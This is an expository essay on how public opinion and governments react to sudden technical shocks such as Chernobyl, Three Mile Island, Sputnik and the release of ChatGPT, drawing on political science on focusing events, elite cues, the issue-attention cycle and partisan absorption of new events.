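# How the public and governments respond to sudden technical shocks, and when existing political conflicts absorb them

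## What a technical shock is, and what it means for politics to absorb one

A technical shock is a sudden event that makes a technology's power or danger newly visible. The public and the government learn of it at about the same time, and for a while both pay attention to a subject that only specialists had followed. Some shocks lead to treaties within months, while others end with the same people having much the same argument as before. Political scientists have studied both outcomes, mostly in disasters, and their concepts apply to technology with some adjustment.

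Shocks come in four kinds:

- An accident: in April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe.
- A demonstration of capability: in 1997 Scottish researchers presented Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.
- A rival's success: in October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit ahead of the United States.
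- A disclosure of hidden risk: in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The same event can be both an accident and a disclosure. Chernobyl was both for most Europeans, because Soviet officials at first concealed it and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, according to an essay on historical precedents for AI in the newsletter The Option Space.

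The nearest established term is "focusing event". The political scientist John Kingdon coined it in 1984 for the crises, powerful symbols and personal experiences that draw officials' attention to a problem. Birkland (2018) considers this definition too broad. Under his own 1997 definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) builds on, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, threatens a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland writes "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

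A technical shock need not cause or threaten harm, as the cloning of Dolly the sheep did not, so the term is a little wider than Birkland's "focusing event". It is much narrower than the "external shocks" of some rival theories, which include recessions and swings in public opinion, because a technical shock must be sudden. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even Covid-19 did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, partly because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over a long period. By the same reasoning, the steady improvement of a technology is not a shock, although a single demonstration of how far it has come may be one.

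People who write about AI often use "warning shot" to mean an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible, but usage varies. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of historical cases, quotes a definition under which only a global catastrophe qualifies, while The Option Space uses the term broadly enough to include the release of ChatGPT.

### Absorption

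Absorption is the process by which people interpret a new event, and fight over it, along the lines of an existing dispute. Dolly the cloned sheep may be an example. Cloning a sheep has little to do with genetically modified crops, and AI Impacts rates Dolly's relevance to them as low. Yet the catalogue lists Dolly among the events behind the European turn against genetically modified food, along with mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed and involved no genetic modification. Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The catalogue gives a sequence of events, not a measured effect, so it doesn't show that Dolly caused the rise. If Dolly did contribute, it was because people were already arguing about tampering with nature.

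The older dispute can be between parties, institutions or states. In party conflict, supporters of rival parties interpret the event according to their existing loyalties. In disputes between institutions, such as an army and a civilian agency or a federal government and its states, each side uses the event to press claims of authority that were already contested. In rivalry between states, governments consider how the event affects their standing against an adversary before they consider what it shows about the technology. Chernobyl could easily have been absorbed by rivalry between states. The Option Space points out that Moscow and Western governments might each have distrusted a conference called by the other. But both blocs belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and through it they agreed on two binding conventions within five months.

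When an old political dispute absorbs a shock, it can block a response or help carry one into law. School shootings in the United States seize attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on a bitterly contested subject, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave the other no room. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska tipped the balance in a long-deadlocked dispute, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

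### How a shared alarm becomes a party question

Almost everyone wants to avoid a meltdown. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), Donald Stokes called issues on which everybody wants the same thing valence issues. Parties compete on them over who can deliver it. On what he called position issues, voters want different things and parties offer different policies. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy to show that one subject can be both: all voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, but they disagree about whether higher or lower taxes will produce it.

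Technical shocks tend to arrive as valence issues, meaning that people share the goal, such as having safe reactors or not falling behind a rival. Once somebody proposes a remedy, people take sides, because remedies cost money, restrict firms and move power from one office to another. A party can also exploit a shock without disputing the goal, by blaming the government for incompetence. An event can therefore become partisan in either way, and a survey that measures only whether people are worried will detect neither well.

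Most voters know little about the remedies, so they look for elite cues, which are signals from a politician, a party or a trusted commentator about which position their side takes. In the standard account, which John Zaller developed and Adam Berinsky extended to wartime opinion, well-informed people move towards the government's policy when leaders agree and towards their own side's position when leaders disagree.

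Guisinger and Saunders (2016) thought that whether such cues outweigh facts depends on the issue, and *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* reports nine similar survey experiments that tested this. Respondents read a description of an international question, such as the rise of China, climate change or the use of military force. They then saw a widely held expert view, attributed to experts with no party label, Republican experts or Democratic experts. Where many people did not yet share the experts' view and the parties had not divided, every version moved opinion, even when the experts came from the opposing party. Where the parties had already divided, people resisted the experts without a label and listened to experts from their own party, which left the two parties further apart.

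The experiments concerned foreign policy, so applying their result to new technologies is an extrapolation. If it holds, scientists can persuade almost anyone about a technology before the parties take it up as an issue, but far fewer people afterwards.

The power of cues is limited. In two experiments, Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that people who had information about a policy responded to it at least as much as to their party's leaders, though people rarely have such information. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue, in Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, that the public also relies on its own principles and takes cues from trusted people who are not politicians. A shock may be one of the rare times when ordinary people have some information, but they can know about an accident without knowing what is in the bills that follow it.

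### Three tests of absorption

Almost any event resembles some earlier one, so it is easy to say after the fact that politics absorbed it. Three questions provide a stricter test of that claim.

The loyalty test is whether prior loyalties predict reactions better after the event than before. If a person's party barely predicts their view of a technology in spring but predicts it well in autumn, party loyalty has come to matter in between. A wide division after the event is not enough, since it may have been just as wide before. The test can also miss absorption if the parties had already divided completely, because they can then absorb the event entirely without any change in the figures.

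The agenda test is whether the measures a government adopted were already on someone's agenda. It is too easy to pass, because governments in a hurry take what is ready. Kingdon's theory is that large changes happen only in a policy window, when a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. The Atomic Energy Agency could draft its Chernobyl conventions quickly because it already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, which shows preparation rather than an existing political conflict. A measure is evidence of absorption only if some people were pushing for it and others were opposing it before the event. Even then, the measure may be minor. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programmes.

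The camps test is whether the opposing sides match earlier ones. The usual evidence is legislative votes, hearing witness lists and signatures on open letters.

The tests can give different answers, as they do for the ozone hole. In 1974, chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for about a decade, while the UN Environment Programme built the framework for a treaty. The agenda test gives a clear yes, because the Montreal Protocol of 1987 settled an argument that began before the hole was discovered. The camps test is less clear, because the old alliances did not last. According to The Option Space, the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and changed sides, and the Reagan administration pressed for a strong treaty despite its general dislike of regulation.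 Existing politics probably absorbed the shock only in part.

### The arithmetic of a partisan response

The loyalty test needs numbers, and the usual headline number, the national average, can hide everything of interest. Let D be the percentage of Democrats who hold some view and R the percentage of Republicans who hold it. The partisan gap is D − R. If the two shares change by dD and dR between one survey and the next, then

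common shift = (dD + dR) / 2

change in the partisan gap = dD − dR

Take an invented case in which a pollster asks whether the government should license a new kind of reactor, before and after an accident.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average of the two | Gap (D − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 40% | 60% | 50% | −20 |
| After | 60% | 40% | 50% | +20 |

Here dD is +20 and dR is −20, so the common shift is zero and the gap has changed by 40 points. The parties have swapped sides, but they are 20 points apart both before and after the accident. A newspaper that printed only the average, or only the size of the gap without its sign, would report that the accident had not changed opinion.

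Something close to this has happened. In June 2013 the press disclosed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records. A survey taken within days, which appears in Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), found that 56% thought the programme acceptable. The comparison that Pew Research Center (2013) drew with January 2006 gives 51% for the earlier date, which looks like a modest rise. Among Republicans, however, acceptance had fallen from 75% to 52%, and among Democrats it had risen from 37% to 64%. The common shift is (27 − 23)/2, or +2 points. The change in the gap is 27 + 23, or +50 points. (The total rose by five because independents also moved, from 44% to 53%, and the common shift leaves them out and gives the two parties equal weight.)

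A Republican was president in 2006 and a Democrat in 2013, and the obvious reading is that many people trust surveillance more when their own party runs it. The gap between the parties also shrank, from 38 points to 12. Good Authority's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013) links the muted division in 2013 to support for the programme from leaders of both parties, as the theory of elite cues would predict.

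Partisan sorting is the movement of two parties' supporters towards opposite sides of a question, and it too can leave the average where it was. *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, by Fiorina, imagines a country of 300 people. The Democrats are 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans are 30 liberals and 70 conservatives, and 100 moderates belong to neither party. If the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties, all Democrats are liberal and all Republicans are conservative. The country still has 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives, and nobody has become more extreme. Fiorina uses "polarization" for a different change, in which the moderates disappear.

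His main real example is abortion. Surveys since the 1970s found that the average American would allow it in about four of six listed circumstances, and this changed little for some forty years. The parties' activists divided early, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took almost two decades after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling to follow. *Once More Unto the Breach* (Fiorina 2024) shows that the pattern held even after the Court reversed that ruling in 2022, with support for legal abortion in all or most cases at 60% in early 2020 and 63% in April 2024. This is only one issue, but if voters can take two decades to sort by party on a new question, a party division that opens within weeks of a technical shock more likely comes from an older conflict that absorbed the event.

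### Why before and after is not enough

These calculations don't show what caused the changes in opinion. In the surveillance case, the two surveys were seven years apart, the presidency changed hands between them, and the questions differed. The 2006 question was about listening to calls and reading emails without court approval, while the 2013 question was about tracking telephone records. The 50-point swing is probably real, because a change of wording would be more likely to move both parties in the same direction than in opposite ones, but the disclosure may have had nothing to do with it.

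Surveys taken closer together help, but they don't remove the effect of existing trends. If support for a rule has been rising by a point a month, a three-point rise between surveys three months apart includes no effect from the shock between them. Sampling error is also a problem. With 400 supporters of each party in each survey and ideal random sampling, the margin of error is about 5 points for the common shift and about 10 for the change in the gap between the parties, which combines the errors in four separate percentages.

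When an event happens to fall during a survey's fieldwork, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, explains that this method assumes the two groups differ only in interview date and that nothing else that matters happened at the same moment. Either assumption can fail. The groups may differ, for example, because pollsters reach the easiest people first or because a frightening event changes who is willing to answer. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, comparisons that should find no effect, on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard methods should have reported a false effect in 5% of these tests, but did so more than twice as often.

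To show convincingly that a shock affected opinion, researchers therefore need surveys that ask the same question each time, including several from before the event to establish the trend. They also need a comparison group or subject that the event should not have affected. This evidence is rarely all available for technical shocks, because pollsters seldom ask about a technology until something has gone wrong with it.

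## How a shock gains public attention and loses it

Public attention to a shock usually builds and fades in the same way. Journalists cover the event heavily because it is new and their rivals are covering it. People who had no opinion about the technology begin to worry. Officials hold hearings, appoint commissions and visit the site, which gives journalists more to report. After some weeks or months, journalists have little new to say, another subject takes over, and most people stop thinking about the shock. Its political effect depends on how much officials do before then and how much of that lasts.

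### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of this sequence comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who was writing about the sudden American interest in pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about most domestic "crises" follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, which has little to do with changes in the problem itself. The cycle has five stages:

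1. Pre-problem: a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when it does.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: often after a dramatic event, people become frightened and also confident that their leaders can solve the problem soon.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog, for example, but people want to drive.
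4. Decline: some people are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are bored. By now another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. Post-problem: interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that officials created in the meantime usually survive.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. These problems tend to hurt only a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lose their excitement quickly. A reactor accident meets all three conditions because few people live near the plant, everyone on the grid uses its electricity, and there is little dramatic to film once the reactor has cooled. A deep recession fits the pattern poorly because many people keep suffering from it and so stay interested.

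Downs offered no measurements, but Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). Using the official directory of the US government, they counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Energy, for instance, had 3 such changes in the 1960s and 40 in the 1970s. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just after.

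Activity then fell, but in the five areas compared it was still on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The increase varied a good deal between areas. Transportation had about 20 changes in each decade before its peak and 22 in the slightly longer period after it, which is no real increase. Housing also shows no lasting rise, and it is not among the five even though it peaked early enough to compare. So the claim that attention has a lasting effect holds only for some subjects.

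Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If they realise it before, their enthusiasm for dealing with a technical shock may fade before the government does anything. If officials have already set up an agency, it has a budget, and its employees and clients will resist its abolition. The speed of the first response may therefore matter more than how long the public stays interested.

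### Which events change what officials discuss

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change the political agenda and others do not. He used news coverage and testimony to congressional committees. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the book, his model explains the attention that follows a disaster by five factors: the amount of media coverage, the damage and deaths, the disaster's scope, the number of people and groups who join the discussion, and their attitude to existing policy.

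The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes involved more political activity. Scientists and engineers had a federal programme for reducing earthquake damage, which they defended and promoted in Congress. Witnesses talked mainly about this programme when a hearing concerned no particular earthquake, but mostly about disaster relief when it concerned a specific one. At hurricane hearings they talked mostly about relief, whether or not the hearing concerned a specific hurricane. A disaster can therefore draw much attention to a subject and still turn the discussion away from prevention.

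Nuclear accidents differ from both because nuclear power already has large, well-organised opponents when an accident happens. Manufacturers, utilities and engineers supported nuclear power and an environmental movement opposed it, so an accident started an argument about whether it had revealed a problem at all. Birkland argued in a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, that groups losing a policy dispute use an event to bring in more participants, while those winning try to contain it. Radiation is also invisible, whereas television can show the dead birds that an oil spill leaves on a beach, so there is more room to dispute how much harm a nuclear accident did.

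The evidence on nuclear accidents is thin, however. The United States has had only one that the whole country noticed, in 1979, and researchers cannot use a single case to separate the effect of the technology from the effects of other events that year.

### Long stability and large jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were interested in the long periods when policy barely changes. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe how these periods are interrupted by large, sudden changes.

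In their explanation, politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to policy subsystems, the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts who normally handle each subject. The members of a subsystem tend to agree with one another and make small adjustments. Their control depends on a favourable public image of their work and on keeping decisions in their own hands. If that image worsens, outsiders become interested and take the matter to other committees, to courts or to state governments, where different people decide. Each move attracts more outsiders, so the change reinforces itself.

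Civilian nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. Through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, a single federal agency both promoted and regulated it, under a sympathetic congressional committee. They coded the tone of decades of magazine articles and found that coverage had turned against the industry by the early 1970s. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977, so this arrangement had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

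Their broader evidence comes from budgets. Suppose officials adjusted spending on each programme in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news. The yearly percentage changes would then follow something close to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A standard measure of departure from this shape is

kurtosis = average of ((x − m) / s)⁴

where x is one year's change, m is the mean change and s is the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight, so a distribution with many extremes scores higher. In later work with James True, Baumgartner and Jones examined US federal budget categories from 1947 onwards and found a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes along with far more very large ones than a bell curve allows. Officials seem to ignore most news and then overreact to some of it.

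This is good evidence for the pattern but weak evidence about shocks, because a war, an election or a slow build-up of pressure can also produce a jump, and the budget figures do not show which cause was responsible. The theory also cannot predict which event will break a subsystem.

### Why some risks alarm people more than others

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much alarm an event will cause. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several small groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while a group of experts on risk put it twentieth. The experts put motor vehicles first, and their ranking closely followed annual deaths. The laypeople feared that nuclear power would cause an exceptionally deadly year, even though they gave it one of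 the lowest estimates of deaths in an ordinary year.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two factors that account for much of the difference in how people perceive hazards. "Dread" combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines being invisible, new, slow to show effects and poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict regulation of it. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. Slovic added that people treat an accident as a signal of whether experts have a technology under control. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little disturbance beyond their families because everybody understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that the experts do not have it under control.

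The two factors work well for averages but are less good at predicting which individuals will be afraid. A person's existing attitude to the technology often predicts that better.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and others, proposes a framework for how alarm spreads. Few people witness an event, so most rely on scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours, each of whom selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on. People then act on what they have heard by moving away, refusing to buy property or demanding new rules. The resulting costs can reach firms and towns that had nothing to do with the event. The same process can also reduce alarm, as with radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer but seldom worries anyone. The term "amplification" is a problem because it implies that the public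 departs from a correct level of alarm, and during an emergency nobody may know what that level is.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Unusually, a film had prepared the public for such an accident. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, had opened in more than six hundred cinemas twelve days earlier. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable (Walker 2004, *Three Mile Island*). Supporters of nuclear power were already sending news organisations material to rebut the film when the accident happened.

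Official statements over the following days contradicted one another. Walker, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, titles his chapters with remarks from the time. Thursday's is "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and Friday's "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". On Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. Over the weekend, federal officials publicly discussed whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, before concluding that it could not.

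The governor advised roughly 3,500 people to leave. About 140,000 did, according to Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them*, or about 40 times as many. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the overreaction because small children needed adults to leave with them, but whole families with nobody in the advised groups also left. Officials did not withdraw the last of their advisories until twelve days after the emergency began.

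Whether the people who left overreacted depends on what they could have known. Very little radiation escaped, and the accident caused no immediate deaths. But the core was in much worse condition than anyone told the public. Victor Gilinsky, then a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Retro Report that investigators discovered only five years later that half the fuel had melted. The people who left had good reason to doubt the reassurances, even though staying would not have harmed most of them.

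Pollsters asked about nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident, so their polls can be used to track opinion from before the accident to after it. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* draws on more than forty polls from roughly the nine months after the accident. The most useful series is from the polling firm Harris, which repeatedly asked whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants.

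| Time of Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October to November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support's lead over opposition fell by 25 points but had regained 18 of them by August. Then a presidential commission published its report on the accident, coverage revived and support dropped again. This resembles the occasional revival in Downs's last stage, except that it came within seven months of the accident. By January 1980, the lead had recovered 11 of the 25 points, so about half of the accident's visible effect was gone within a year.

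The accident hardly changed opinion on other questions. In October 1978, Harris found that people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, and when another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers were almost the same. The large change in opinion on this point had come earlier, since Walker cites a 1956 poll in which 69% had "no fear" of a local plant. According to Resources for the Future, people interpreted the accident according to what they already thought. Supporters saw that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents saw that luck had prevented a catastrophe. At this stage, the existing dispute over nuclear power, rather than conflict between the parties, absorbed the accident.

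HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports a separate poll in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion. Only 23% wanted all the plants closed. These figures depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Across twelve questions about building more plants, Resources for the Future found that opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how much the wording reassured people about safety, which is more than it shifted after the accident.

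Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports polls showing that 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese had heard of the Three Mile Island accident, though its effect on support for nuclear power varied considerably between countries. In America, a year after the accident, the anti-nuclear activist Richard Pollock complained to The Christian Science Monitor, in *What's happened since TMI*, that it was "almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred".

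Support weakened in the long run, but the accident is only one possible cause. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* dates the real fall to 1982, when the energy crisis had passed and new plants no longer seemed necessary. This doesn't fully explain the decline, because Harris recorded a steep drop immediately after the accident, but it fits the later record better than fear alone. Support fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, even though no comparable American accident occurred in those ten years and the share of people who thought a serious one likely did not change. By 2019, Gallup found the country split 49% to 49%.

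### Did the accident end reactor building?

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. These dates do not support the common claim that the accident stopped the construction of nuclear plants in the country.

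The boom had depended on underpriced plants and expectations of fast-growing electricity demand. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, and expected to lose money on it. Its competitor Westinghouse responded with similar offers. As Walker describes, the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts but persuaded utilities that nuclear power was competitive, and a rush of orders followed. Then construction costs and interest rates rose, and after the oil crisis of 1973 electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, so they had less need for new power stations of any kind.

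US utilities finished many of the reactors they were already building when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and the number in operation rose from about 70 that year to about 110 in 1990. The accident did make those plants more expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year and then required costly changes to equipment and training, which probably led utilities to cancel some half-built plants. The accident may also have discouraged utilities from ordering more reactors later, but we can't observe how many they would have ordered otherwise. Given weak demand, the number may well have been close to zero.

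### Attention after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a shock caused by a demonstration of capability rather than an accident. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied the reaction on Twitter in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 3.8 million posts that 1.6 million users wrote in the first two months, and used a language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT. They also inferred users' occupations and countries from their profiles where possible.

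About half the posts were neutral and 31% were positive. The number of posts fell in mid-December, as the issue-attention cycle would suggest, but rose again in January with news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Unlike a damaged reactor, a company that keeps releasing products can restart the cycle.

People whose jobs required programming joined the discussion earlier, and those whose jobs required mathematics were more positive. People whose jobs required a lot of writing joined later and were less positive. One wave of hostility came on 10 December, when writers, editors and art directors objected after a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Users from countries that score high on individualism posted earlier, as the researchers had predicted, but were unexpectedly more negative.

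The discussion became less positive over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to new participants rather than to early users changing their minds. Suppose 100 people post in the first week and 40 of them are enthusiastic. Another 100 join later, of whom 20 are enthusiastic. If all 200 then post, the enthusiastic share has fallen from 40% to 30% even though nobody changed their mind. The researchers found that the later a user first posted, the less positive that user's average stance was. This supports their explanation, but it compares different users. Showing that the early enthusiasts stayed enthusiastic would require comparing the same people's earlier and later posts.

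Over the next two years, prominent people issued many warnings about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause in development, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings produced little public interest in regulation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose with news stories about suicides that people linked to chatbots, particularly that of Adam Raine, a teenager.

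The researchers, several of whom work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine losing a child, and a vivid example makes similar cases seem more likely. In the researchers' test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst.

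The warnings about AI may have concerned people without holding their attention. Around 60% say they are concerned about loss of control over AI when pollsters ask about it, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, but people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment when nobody prompts them. Slovic's work seems to predict that the warnings would hold attention, since extinction through an unfamiliar technology ought to score very high on both dread and the unknown. But Slovic, like the pollsters who asked about loss of control, had people rate hazards that he put in front of them.

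A simpler explanation than the psychological ones is that a death that leads to a lawsuit is an event, with a victim, a location and new developments to report the next day, while an open letter has none of these. Unlike the earlier warnings, the stories of August 2025 were about both actual events and a harm that people could easily imagine, so it is impossible to tell from the search figures which difference mattered. The AI incidents of 2026 come closer to separating the two, because they were real events but involved more remote dangers.

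### What searches and posts can measure

Search and social media records have an advantage over surveys because they cover the days before an unexpected shock and can show to the hour when interest rose and how long it lasted. Posts can also show who joined a discussion first.

Search figures are much worse at measuring what the public wants than what it is paying attention to. People who favour a rule have little reason to search for it, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which broad majorities support strong regulation of AI even though hardly anyone was looking it up. Those who do search may be worried parents or students writing an essay. A reading near zero can also mislead, because Google's public tool reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest point in the chosen period. One large spike can therefore make all earlier interest look negligible.

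Twitter users are not a cross-section of any country, and most of them post nothing about a given subject, so the tone of posts can't be treated as public opinion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues consider this unrepresentative sample useful for their purpose because Twitter attracted people with a professional interest in technology. They could assign an occupation to fewer than a third of their users. Their classifier agreed with human judgement on 87% of the posts they checked, which is good for this kind of work but means that it got about one in eight wrong. Searches and most posts don't show party affiliation, so the loyalty test still requires surveys.

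## How party competition gave Sputnik its meaning

People can pay close attention to an event without knowing what to make of it. Politicians then compete to define the problem, by explaining what went wrong and who is responsible, because the explanation people accept determines which remedies seem fitting. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Americans heard conflicting accounts that it was a harmless scientific achievement, that a thrifty president had neglected the nation's defences, and that the schools were failing. Most of those who blamed the budget or the schools had been criticizing them for years.

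### What people knew on 4 October 1957

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal sphere, 22 inches across, that transmitted radio signals. The launch was not a complete surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and the Soviet government had recently claimed a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). But most Americans had assumed their country would be first.

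Many of them now concluded that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also drop a nuclear warhead on an American city. That was only partly right. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of President Dwight Eisenhower's decisions, Soviet guidance systems were poor and Soviet warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone. The rocket was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make light instruments. American officials did not know this in October.

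The United States also had a suitable rocket before Sputnik. In September 1956 an army missile had climbed to 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but the army's rocket designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to put one on board. The administration had given the satellite project to a navy laboratory, which was developing a new rocket called Vanguard, to keep the project from interfering with military missiles. Four days after Sputnik, the deputy defence secretary told Eisenhower that the army could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. The United States had come second largely because the administration put military missiles ahead of a satellite, which made it easy to blame the president.

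### A calm public and an alarmed capital

A year after the launch, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the opinion polls in a talk recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). He described a public that was mostly untroubled. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked how the United States compared with the Soviet Union, 46% said it was at least level, 36% said it was behind but would catch up, and only 13% said it had fallen dangerously behind. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public's mood by the amount of news coverage.

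Later historians have argued much the same. Yanek Mieczkowski, quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, says that politicians and journalists created the crisis and that most Americans did not panic. Roger Launius told SpaceNews that he also doubts the public was shocked.

Some evidence points the other way. Within two weeks of the launch, the US Information Agency, which followed opinion abroad, wrote of "near-hysteria" in the United States, in an analysis that NASA, the US space agency, has republished. But the agency called its analysis informal, and it was mainly about foreign reactions. Eisenhower's popularity also fell, from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November. That autumn he had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce the desegregation of a school, and the economy was weakening. The pollster Claude Robinson found that the decline had come in the summer and that Sputnik had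 not added to it. (Robinson had founded the Opinion Research Corporation, so his findings and the figures that Michael cited may not be independent.)

The public was calm about Sputnik without having carefully assessed the danger. In Baltimore, only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of coverage hardly changed this. People who know so little about a subject can be calm about it and still accept whatever account their party's leaders offer.

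### The contest over blame

Eisenhower tried to present Sputnik as a scientific matter. His press secretary said the United States had never considered itself in a race, and on 9 October the president told reporters that the satellite raised his apprehensions "not one iota". But he said he wished the country were further ahead with missiles, and that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage. Many people took his calm for complacency. NASA's history of these weeks describes an unfair but popular picture of a president who played golf while events got out of hand.

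Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat from Missouri, immediately called Sputnik further proof of Soviet superiority in missiles and blamed the administration for slowing its own programme "for fiscal reasons". Symington had been secretary of the air force under Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman, and had led Senate hearings in 1956 on whether America was losing its lead in air power. The satellite gave him new evidence for a complaint he was already making. Republicans answered that Truman had neglected missiles between 1945 and 1951. Von Braun, who had a stake in the dispute, also dated the neglect to those years.

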